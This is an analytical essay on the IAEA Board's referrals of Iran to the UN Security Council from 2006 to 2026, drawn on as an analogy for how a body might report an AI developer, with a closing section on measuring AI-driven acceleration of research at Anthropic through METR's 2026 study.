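Iran had a better case against the Board's requests. The Congressional Research Service notes that no international obligation required Iran to suspend enrichment or ratify the Additional Protocol. The Board could only urge Iran to do both, and the governments that negotiated the suspension had called it voluntary.

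That changed in July 2006, when the Security Council made the suspension mandatory under Chapter VII. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the duty to obey such a decision overrides a country's other treaties. Iran's objection to the procedure had been weak throughout, and within six months of the referral it could no longer rely on its rights under the NPT to refuse the demands. Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA's lawyers to publish an official rebuttal, but they had not done so by 2009, and he thought their silence had spread confusion.

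### From the Board to sanctions

A State Department official told Kerr in February 2006 how Washington hoped to proceed. The Council would first issue a statement, then a binding resolution, then sanctions aimed at Iran's leaders, and tougher measures if those failed. The official expected the first sanctions by mid to late summer. They took until December, but otherwise the Council largely followed the plan. Its president issued a statement on 29 March 2006 that called on Iran to take the steps the Board had listed. Six resolutions followed:

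| Resolution | Date | Main effect | Vote (for–against–abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | Made the suspension of enrichment mandatory and gave Iran a month; no sanctions | 14–1–0 |
| 1737 | December 2006 | First sanctions, on nuclear and missile trade; suspension extended to heavy-water work | 15–0–0 |
| 1747 | March 2007 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more frozen assets | 15–0–0 |
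| 1803 | March 2008 | Travel bans and further trade limits | 14–0–1 |
| 1835 | September 2008 | Repeated earlier demands; no new sanctions | 15–0–0 |
| 1929 | June 2010 | Ban on selling heavy weapons to Iran and on its work on nuclear-capable missiles | 12–2–1 |

Russia and China voted for all six. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own fuel-swap deal with Iran, voted against the last.

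### What Iran withdrew and what it built

Two days before the February vote, Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned the Board that a referral would end all voluntary cooperation. Two days after the vote, Iran told the agency that it would no longer apply the Additional Protocol, and asked it to remove any seals and cameras that the safeguards agreement did not require. The agency did so on 12 February. Inspectors could still visit declared plants, but they lost access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts, which had given them one way to tell whether centrifuges were going to a plant they didn't know about.

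A holder that relied on AI developers to volunteer data would have the same weakness. If it reported a company, the company could that same day stop supplying any data the law didn't require, just when the holder would need it most.

In March 2007 Iran also returned to its old rule on new plants, under which it would give notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own. In September 2009 Iran revealed that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, near Qom, and cited the old rule to justify not reporting it earlier. It also kept inspectors from checking the design of the Arak reactor until August 2009. The agency's legal adviser said Iran's refusal to provide reactor designs was inconsistent with its obligations but found it "difficult to conclude" that this alone was non-compliance. The Board did not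 make a second finding of non-compliance over any of these actions.

Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors under its safeguards agreement. By 2015 only Japan received more inspections, according to Findlay. A work plan agreed in August 2007 settled most of the agency's older questions. The main exception was the alleged weapons research, on which ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published a 14-page annex in November 2011. He described the information behind it as "overall, credible". Ten meetings between the agency and Iran from January 2012 to May 2013 did not resolve the issue.

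Iran expanded enrichment throughout the years in which the Council ordered it to stop. On 15 February 2006 it began feeding gas into a chain of 10 centrifuges. It had about 3,000 machines at Natanz by November 2007. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordow, and roughly half were enriching uranium. By then it had produced about 10 tonnes of uranium gas enriched to as much as 5 per cent, the level for power reactors, which would have been enough for several bombs if enriched further. From 2010 Iran also enriched a smaller amount to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

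### The 2015 deal

Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, use only about 5,000 of them to enrich uranium, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It made the core of the Arak reactor unusable. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol almost ten years after it had stopped, and went back to giving early notice of new plants.

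In exchange, the Council agreed to end its six resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016. The Council kept a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions in a way that no veto could block.

The inquiry into Iran's past weapons research ended in a compromise. In December 2015 Amano reported no sign of such work after 2009, but he found some of Iran's explanations implausible and said Iran had not cooperated enough to settle every concern. The Board closed the matter anyway. Findlay finds it very unusual that Amano's report announced no further work on the open questions.

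### The coalition and its price

Supporters of the referral can point out that Russia and China voted for it, then for six resolutions, and then helped negotiate the deal. Without a Board decision, the Council would have had a much weaker basis for sanctions that bound every UN member.

But the referral did not create this coalition, since the six governments agreed on 30 January 2006, before the Board met. Russia and China joined because Iran had restarted its research even after their own alternative was tried. The delay probably mattered more than the vote. A referral in November 2003 would have gone to a Council that had split bitterly over Iraq that year, and it would have come at the urging of an American administration whose motives other members distrusted.

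The referral's part in the 2015 deal is harder to isolate, because the deal came more than nine years later. The heaviest economic pressure came from American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, which went well beyond what the Council had ordered. Iran's politics also changed in 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the first suspension with the Europeans a decade earlier. And the six powers gave up the demand that had divided the two sides in 2005 and let Iran keep enriching uranium.

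Critics who say the referral hardened Iran's position are right about inspectors' access. Larijani had warned that Iran would restrict access if it was referred, and it did so within days. The critics' case is weaker on enrichment, because Iran restarted conversion in August 2005 and removed the seals at Natanz in January 2006, both before the referral. The Board's September 2005 finding of non-compliance may have contributed to the removal of the seals, but Iran had already broken the suspension before that finding.

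An international commission on disarmament complained in 2009 that a delay of nearly three years had put the agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins answers that the delay between November 2003 and the finding was less than two years, and that governments had chosen it deliberately. In return, Iran did not resume feeding gas into centrifuges until February 2006, and inspectors spent more than two years visiting places otherwise closed to them. American intelligence agencies also concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted organised work on a weapon in autumn 2003, when the threat of referral was new. The invasion of Iraq that spring explains the halt at least as well as the threat does, and neither explanation can be ruled out.

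This evidence suggests that the threat of referral achieved more than the referral itself, and sooner. Once the Board had referred Iran, Iran no longer had a reason to offer extra access to avoid referral. The six powers then had to offer sanctions relief to regain that access, which they could do only because Russia and China had voted for the sanctions. When the Board referred Iran again in September 2026, both countries voted against the referral, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

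## Iran 2025 to 2026: a finding, a war and a divided Council

The Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The Board referred the case to the Security Council 15 months later. By then the Council's permanent members disagreed about whether the UN's existing sanctions on Iran were in force.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that counts as weapons-grade. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

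### The finding of 12 June 2025

The finding, which appears in full in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned much older material. Grossi had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had never given a technically credible explanation for them. The agency believed the three places had belonged to an "undeclared, structured programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Western officials suspect it was a weapons programme.

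Iran then kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when somebody removed it. The agency does not know where it went, and could not account for some of the uranium that Iranian scientists used in metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000.

The Board found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over this material amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It added that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, which is the test in paragraph 19 of the standard agreement. It also said the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence under Article III.B.4, and so used all three routes to the Council at once. Nineteen governors voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained.

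The Board expressed concern about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent but did not treat it as a breach, because a safeguards agreement does not limit the level of enrichment. It also did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

As in 2005, the Board put off the referral and promised to "address the timing and content" of its report later. The four sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, explained a year later in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that they had wanted to give Iran more time to change course. Iran first responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and higher production, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*.

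### Did the finding license the attack?

The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian officials have blamed the IAEA for giving Israel a justification for the bombing. The IAEA gave Israel no legal justification, because only the Security Council can authorise force and the Board had not yet referred the case to it. In the same resolution, the Board supported a diplomatic solution, including the talks between the United States and Iran that were due to resume that weekend.

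The political version of the claim is harder to dismiss, because a government can more easily defend bombing another country's nuclear plants if 19 governors have just declared that country in breach. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the strikes mainly by citing a danger that the Board had not found. He said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. He also said that in November 2024 he had ordered the attack to be prepared. If so, the vote cannot have prompted the decision, though it may have influenced the date.

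The timing alone cannot show whether Israel waited for the Board's vote to gain diplomatic cover or whether the two events coincided by chance. On the day of the vote, UN Geneva was already reporting rumours of an impending Israeli attack. Inspectors were also due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, which Iran had declared just before the attack, but they never got there. Israeli cabinet papers from early June would show whether ministers discussed the vote when they chose the day.

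Grossi has tried to separate the agency from how others use its work. In October 2025 he said that people often misquoted the agency and that Iran was not developing nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025). This is consistent with the finding, which concerned a programme that had ended two decades earlier and Iran's refusal to explain it. Israel has continued to cite the Board, and its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, said another Board resolution in June 2026 underlined Iran's "clear violation of its NPT commitments", according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

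The evidence supports a modest version of Iran's complaint. Defenders of the attack could cite the finding, but nothing shows that Israel would have held back without it. A rival government could use a holder's warning about an AI developer in the same way, however carefully the holder worded it.

### How inspectors lost access

The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025, and the 12-day war destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan. On the same day, Grossi told the Security Council that there was still a chance for diplomacy, and that the non-proliferation regime could collapse if that chance was lost (Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*).

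Iran then passed a law that gave its Supreme National Security Council control over inspectors' access, according to Iran International. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites and had carried out about a dozen inspections by the autumn, but they could not visit Natanz, Fordow or the bombed facilities at Isfahan. Even so, Grossi told the Financial Times that it was not yet necessary to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA chief demands Iran’s cooperation boost with UN agency*.

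On 9 September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites as well. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution urging Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, responded by formally ending the Cairo agreement.

Pressure from the Board again seems to have reduced the inspectors' access, though mostly in a formal sense. Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had already called the agreement void and, according to the agency, had taken no steps to carry it out.

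The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and almost all remaining verification stopped. Accounts of the preceding months differ. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, says Iran had halted visits to all but one of the undamaged sites after late 2025 (FDD (2026)). Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says the agency inspected undamaged sites until the new war began. The sponsors complained only that Iran had repeatedly delayed such visits. All agree that the exception was the Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr, which inspectors visited in June 2026.

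The agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran chose to build them. Davenport thinks the stockpile and some centrifuges most likely survived the 2025 strikes. The agency can no longer verify how much material there is, in what form, or where, but it does have that earlier estimate. In North Korea, inspectors never learned how much plutonium they were looking for.

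### Snapback

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the procedure that restored the old UN sanctions. Under resolution 2231, a party to the 2015 deal could notify the Council if it believed another party had significantly failed to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure it could veto only the relief.

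On 19 September 2025 South Korea, which held the Council presidency, put forward the required draft to extend Iran's sanctions relief. The draft failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports. China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour. A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal for six months, and lost by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025).

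The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile work, asset freezes and travel bans. They came back more than 11 months before the Board referred Iran to the Council, so the referral did not cause them.

### Are the sanctions in force?

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. Russia gave its reasons in the Council on 9 June 2026, in a speech transcribed in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It argued that the three European governments had no right to use the deal's penalties because they had broken the deal themselves. It said they had also skipped the dispute procedure in Vienna that the deal required first, so their letter was not a valid notification and the vote of 19 September had no effect. On Russia's account, Resolution 2231 then expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and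 Iran's nuclear programme left the Council's agenda with it.

The Europeans reply that Iran had systematically broken its commitments since 2019, and that they negotiated with it until the summer of 2025. They argue that snapback was complete three weeks before the expiry date, so only the paragraphs that had suspended the sanctions lapsed in October.

The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. A party only had to believe there had been a significant failure, and the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted otherwise. Russia's point about the dispute procedure is more substantial, because under the deal a complaining government was expected to try that procedure first. The American withdrawal in 2018 also makes it easy to see why Iran finds the outcome unjust, although the Europeans, not the United States, triggered snapback.

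Neither side can make the other follow its reading, whoever is right. In June 2026 eight countries, including the United States, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, but two permanent members say there are no sanctions to apply.

The dispute has also stalled the 1737 committee, which is supposed to oversee the sanctions and is named after the resolution that created it. By July 2026 the Council had not agreed on a chair for it, and the disagreement was also delaying the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. The country holding the Council presidency was acting as chair, and Russia and China blocked the committee's quarterly report. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed letting the UN Secretariat report in the meantime (United Nations' *Security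 Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

### An old complaint and a new one

When the Board took up Iran again on 10 June 2026, it had two separate complaints. The first, which led to the 2025 finding, was that Iran had hidden material and activities decades ago and had refused since 2019 to explain them. The second was that, since the strikes, Iran had refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or tell the agency what had happened to the declared uranium there.

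The text of the resolution shows that the IAEA Board made the non-compliance finding in June 2025, before the bombing. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, instead date the finding to June 2026 and attribute it to the lack of access after the bombing.

Iran's main defence is that the American and Israeli attacks disrupted safeguards, which addresses only the newer complaint. The attacks cannot explain why Iran failed to account for the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad in the six years before them. Newsday reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in June 2026 that the attacks had destroyed the "legal, technical, and operational foundations" for normal safeguards. He added that Iran had let inspectors into all the unaffected sites. Russia told the Council that the attacks were the sole cause of the problems with inspections.

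Iran has a better, though incomplete, case on the newer complaint. Inspectors cannot safely enter a bombed tunnel in a country that is still under attack. But the agency has also asked for information, and Iran could report on its stockpile without admitting inspectors. It may fear that such a report would help attackers find their target in the next air raid. The sponsors accept that Iran faces "extenuating circumstances" but say that its cooperation still falls far short of what the law requires. They quote Grossi's view that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

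The June resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board called on Iran to give detailed information about its enriched uranium and admit inspectors immediately. It again did not refer Iran to the Security Council, but said it was ready to take further action, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. The sponsors told Iran that it had "another opportunity to change course".

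On 17 June the United States and Iran signed an interim ceasefire agreement that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal on the nuclear programme. Fighting resumed within weeks, and on 8 July President Trump reportedly said the ceasefire was over.

### The referral of 9 September 2026

On 1 September the agency reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage". Eight days later the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. One state did not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News. That week the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

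In the draft that the Associated Press saw, the Board asked Grossi to send its new resolution and the earlier ones to the Council. The Council therefore received the 2025 finding and the later complaint about access together.

Najafi called the decision "dangerous and entirely counterproductive" and said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The next day the American ambassador, Wells Griffith, said on behalf of the sponsors that the resolution was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". He hoped the Council would hold Iran to account.

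The objection to the legal basis is weak because the Board had made a formal finding under Article XII.C. Criticism on political grounds is stronger, since one of the four sponsors had bombed the sites that Iran was refusing to open and was still at war with Iran. That does not excuse Iran's earlier silence, but it made it easy for Russia and China to present the referral as part of the war.

Support had declined from Iraq's case in 1991 to Syria's in 2011, but it rose in this vote. The Board's membership had not changed since June, yet two more governors voted in favour and two fewer abstained. However, Russia and China, which had both supported the 2006 referral, did not vote in favour.

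### One count, two results

The sponsors quickly ran into this problem. The day after the referral, Western governments pressed in New York to revive the sanctions committee, and Russia and China opposed them (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the mandate of the committee's panel of experts beyond 26 September, when it was due to run out. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft.

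The vote count had been the same in June and July, when Russia asked the Council to vote on whether to discuss Iran. Those votes were procedural, so no veto applied and the meetings went ahead, but the September vote was substantive, so the draft failed.

| Date | Body | Question | For–against–abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Passed |
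| 19 September 2025 | Council | Continue sanctions relief | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Council | Extend the deal for six months | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 20 November 2025 | Board | Urge full cooperation | 19–3–12 | Passed |
| 9 June 2026 | Council | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |
| 10 June 2026 | Board | Demand stockpile data and access | 21–3–10 | Passed |
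| 10 July 2026 | Council | Hold a meeting on resolution 2231 | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |
| 9 September 2026 | Board | Refer Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Council | Extend the experts' mandate | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |

The veto also exposed a gap in snapback. Its designers had prevented permanent members from blocking the return of sanctions, but not from vetoing the regular renewals that the panel's mandate needed. Russia had ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024 by vetoing its renewal.

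Russia argued on 17 September that the meeting had no legal basis, because the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue the previous October. The United States accused Russia and China of suppressing reports that would implicate them. It said it would now focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain said Russia and China were shielding Iran while it accelerated enrichment. The IAEA could not have confirmed that enrichment was accelerating, because its inspectors had not been inside an Iranian enrichment plant for more than a year.

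Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto, though it cannot overturn one. It discussed the Iran veto on 1 October. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes "in the midst of negotiations". Hedda Samson of the European Union replied that no member state should keep the Council from working properly. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that such debates cannot replace action by the Council (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). The debate ended with a plan to send the Council a summary.

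The Council discussed the referral on 27 October, 48 days after the Board's vote. Grossi asked Iran to provide information and access "without any further delay", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia rejected the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, as Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) reports. Iran's representative condemned the Western members for their silence about the attacks. By early December 2026, no Council resolution or statement on the referral had been reported. In 1993, by contrast, the Council agreed on a bland statement about North Korea within a week.

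### Iran after the referral

Iran has made its return to inspections depend on the war. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *IAEA story, Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

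The agency's report of 13 November shows that little had changed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant. Seventeen months after inspectors were due to visit, they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Grossi had scaled down his request and was urging Iran to take "incremental steps".

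When the Board met on 19 November, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

Some Iranian politicians want to go further and leave the NPT. On 20 September, 11 days after the referral, the lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent bill to withdraw. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would not leave, citing instructions from higher officials. He thought withdrawal would make sense only once Iran had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating it could be damaging, according to the Egyptian outlet Vetogate (2026).

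The deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said in late September that parliament would consider withdrawing from the NPT (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In mid-November a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). By early December there was no report that Iran had given the three months' notice the treaty requires. The bill's sponsor attributed it to the attacks, so the referral may have affected its timing more than its purpose.

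### What the referral had changed by December 2026

The referral put the Board's findings formally before the Council and gave Grossi an occasion to ask there for access. It also gave the Council a reason to discuss Iran that does not depend on snapback, since even a government that thinks resolution 2231 has expired can receive a new report under the IAEA's Statute. In practice this separate reason made little difference, because Russia contested the October meeting and the Council had already met on Iran several times that year without a referral.

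The vote brought no new UN sanctions and no inspections. It also cannot be blamed for the loss of access, which was nearly complete six months earlier.

The threat of referral had also lost most of its force before the Board carried it out. Unlike in 2003, Iran had already suffered sanctions and war, so it had little left to avoid by cooperating.

The referral could still matter if the war ends in an agreement. Under the ceasefire terms of June 2026, the Security Council would endorse any final nuclear deal, and Iran would want that deal to close its case there. In return, the sponsors could ask for answers about Turquzabad and the missing uranium. Russia and China would have less reason to object to a settlement that Iran had signed.

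## What an AI referral would need: a rule, a measurement and a recipient

The IAEA Board could refer Iran because Iran had accepted safeguards by treaty, inspectors had found uranium particles that Iran could not explain, and the agency's Statute named the Security Council as a recipient. AI research has no counterpart to any of these. No treaty limits how quickly a company may improve its models, and no AI developer works under an agreement between its government and an international inspectorate. Researchers also still disagree about how to measure the speed of improvement.

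### Three possible triggers

A holder might report a developer for crossing an agreed limit, for refusing agreed access, or for research that was lawful but dangerous to other countries.

A breach of a limit would be the easiest case to explain. Governments would agree in advance on a number, such as a maximum amount of computing power, and the holder would report any developer that exceeded it. The 2015 nuclear deal used limits like this, including a 300-kilogram cap on Iran's low-enriched uranium.

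The nearest thing to a speed limit for AI research is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it if the company sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power.

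Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks the company has already met it, though she did not take part in METR's own study of Anthropic. Anthropic set the threshold itself, so crossing it would break no law or treaty.

The IAEA first referred North Korea to the Security Council because it had refused inspectors access. A holder could make a similar case against an AI developer from its letters and visit records, without knowing how fast the research was going. But refusing access is a breach only if there was a duty to grant it, and AI developers mostly have no such duty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, finds that US companies disclose most information about automated research voluntarily or not at all.

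Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent worried the Board even though it broke no safeguards limit. The IAEA can notify the Security Council of such a danger without finding a breach, and the Council can treat a situation as a threat to peace even if it is legal. Danger without a breach is the only trigger that could cover self-accelerating AI research today. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a rival government could describe any commercial lead as a threat, and the developer could not point to a rule it had obeyed.

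If governments ever negotiate an agreement, a duty to give access would be the most practical place to start, because they would not first have to settle how much acceleration is too much. That question depends on measurements that are still in dispute.

### Automation and acceleration

A company can automate much of its research without speeding it up. IFP considers this possible even if AI does all of the work, because experiments may run short of computing power or new ideas may become harder to find. Research can also speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked this possibility.

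A holder would therefore need both kinds of data:

| What a holder could record | What it would indicate | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code and experiments that AI produces, and how often staff review them | Automation | More code is not always more useful code |
| Scores of successive models on the same tests | Acceleration | Tests favour tasks with answers that a computer can check |
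| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Progress in algorithms | The result depends on which tasks define the level |
| Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text | Whether models improve faster than added computing power explains | A lower loss does not translate neatly into useful abilities |
| Division of chips between research and paying customers | Where the company puts its resources | A shift may have commercial reasons |

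Anthropic's figures for code show how uncertain the step from automation to acceleration is. The company reported that its code output in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much this raised the productivity of the company's researchers. In the simplest version of the estimate, published by METR (2026), the productivity gain is that multiple raised to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half, the gain is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other assumptions gave between 2.3 and 2.9.

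Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the inference. AI may write longer code for the same job, and teams may try many more ideas without finding good ones more often. People can also save time on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an elaborate dashboard for their data. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

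Tests of AI models have a related weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On mostly software tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. But the same update included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

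Models may be better at judgement when the goal is clear. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent. A holder that looked only at results like this could overestimate how much of a research programme AI can run, because much of the work is deciding which problem to pursue.

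### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the closest anyone has come to doing a holder's job. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

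METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

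The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the material, including METR's reasons for crediting AI.

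Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than a doubling of research effort. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, or three times their old rate. To allow for different starting assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

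Better algorithms in turn require labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, discoveries grow with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly 10, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12.

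The agreement between those two numbers only weakly supports Cotra's model. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers about such gains, and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing. But her calculation shows how the same company could have a tenfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in progress.

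Measurements from outside the company showed less sign of a change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures had accelerated at about the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived in 2024. Epoch cautioned that the speedup might not extend beyond areas such as mathematics and programming. IFP reports that Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, while Anthropic's tests suggested one. In November, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, had beaten the earlier trend.

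The evidence makes faster progress at Anthropic likely, but it does not yet establish self-accelerating research. METR's estimate would also fit a single change from one steady pace to another twice as fast. Showing that each advance speeds up the next would require evidence that the pace keeps rising over several generations of models, and one year of data contains few of them. Cotra reasonably replies that AI must contribute more and more just to sustain a doubled pace as ideas get harder to find. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

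### Plutonium isotopes and performance scores

The samples from North Korea were better evidence than an index of AI test scores. Plutonium-241 decays at the same rate in every country, so foreign laboratories could date the samples without relying on North Korea's records. The measured pace of AI progress depends on which tests go into an index, which models researchers include and which period they use as a baseline. The developer also holds most of the data.

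Inspectors in North Korea also had a declaration to check their results against. Anthropic made a similar declaration in August 2026, reporting publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

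METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold. The measurement is too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. A holder should therefore treat a figure close to a limit, like North Korea's missing 60 grams, as a reason to ask for more evidence.

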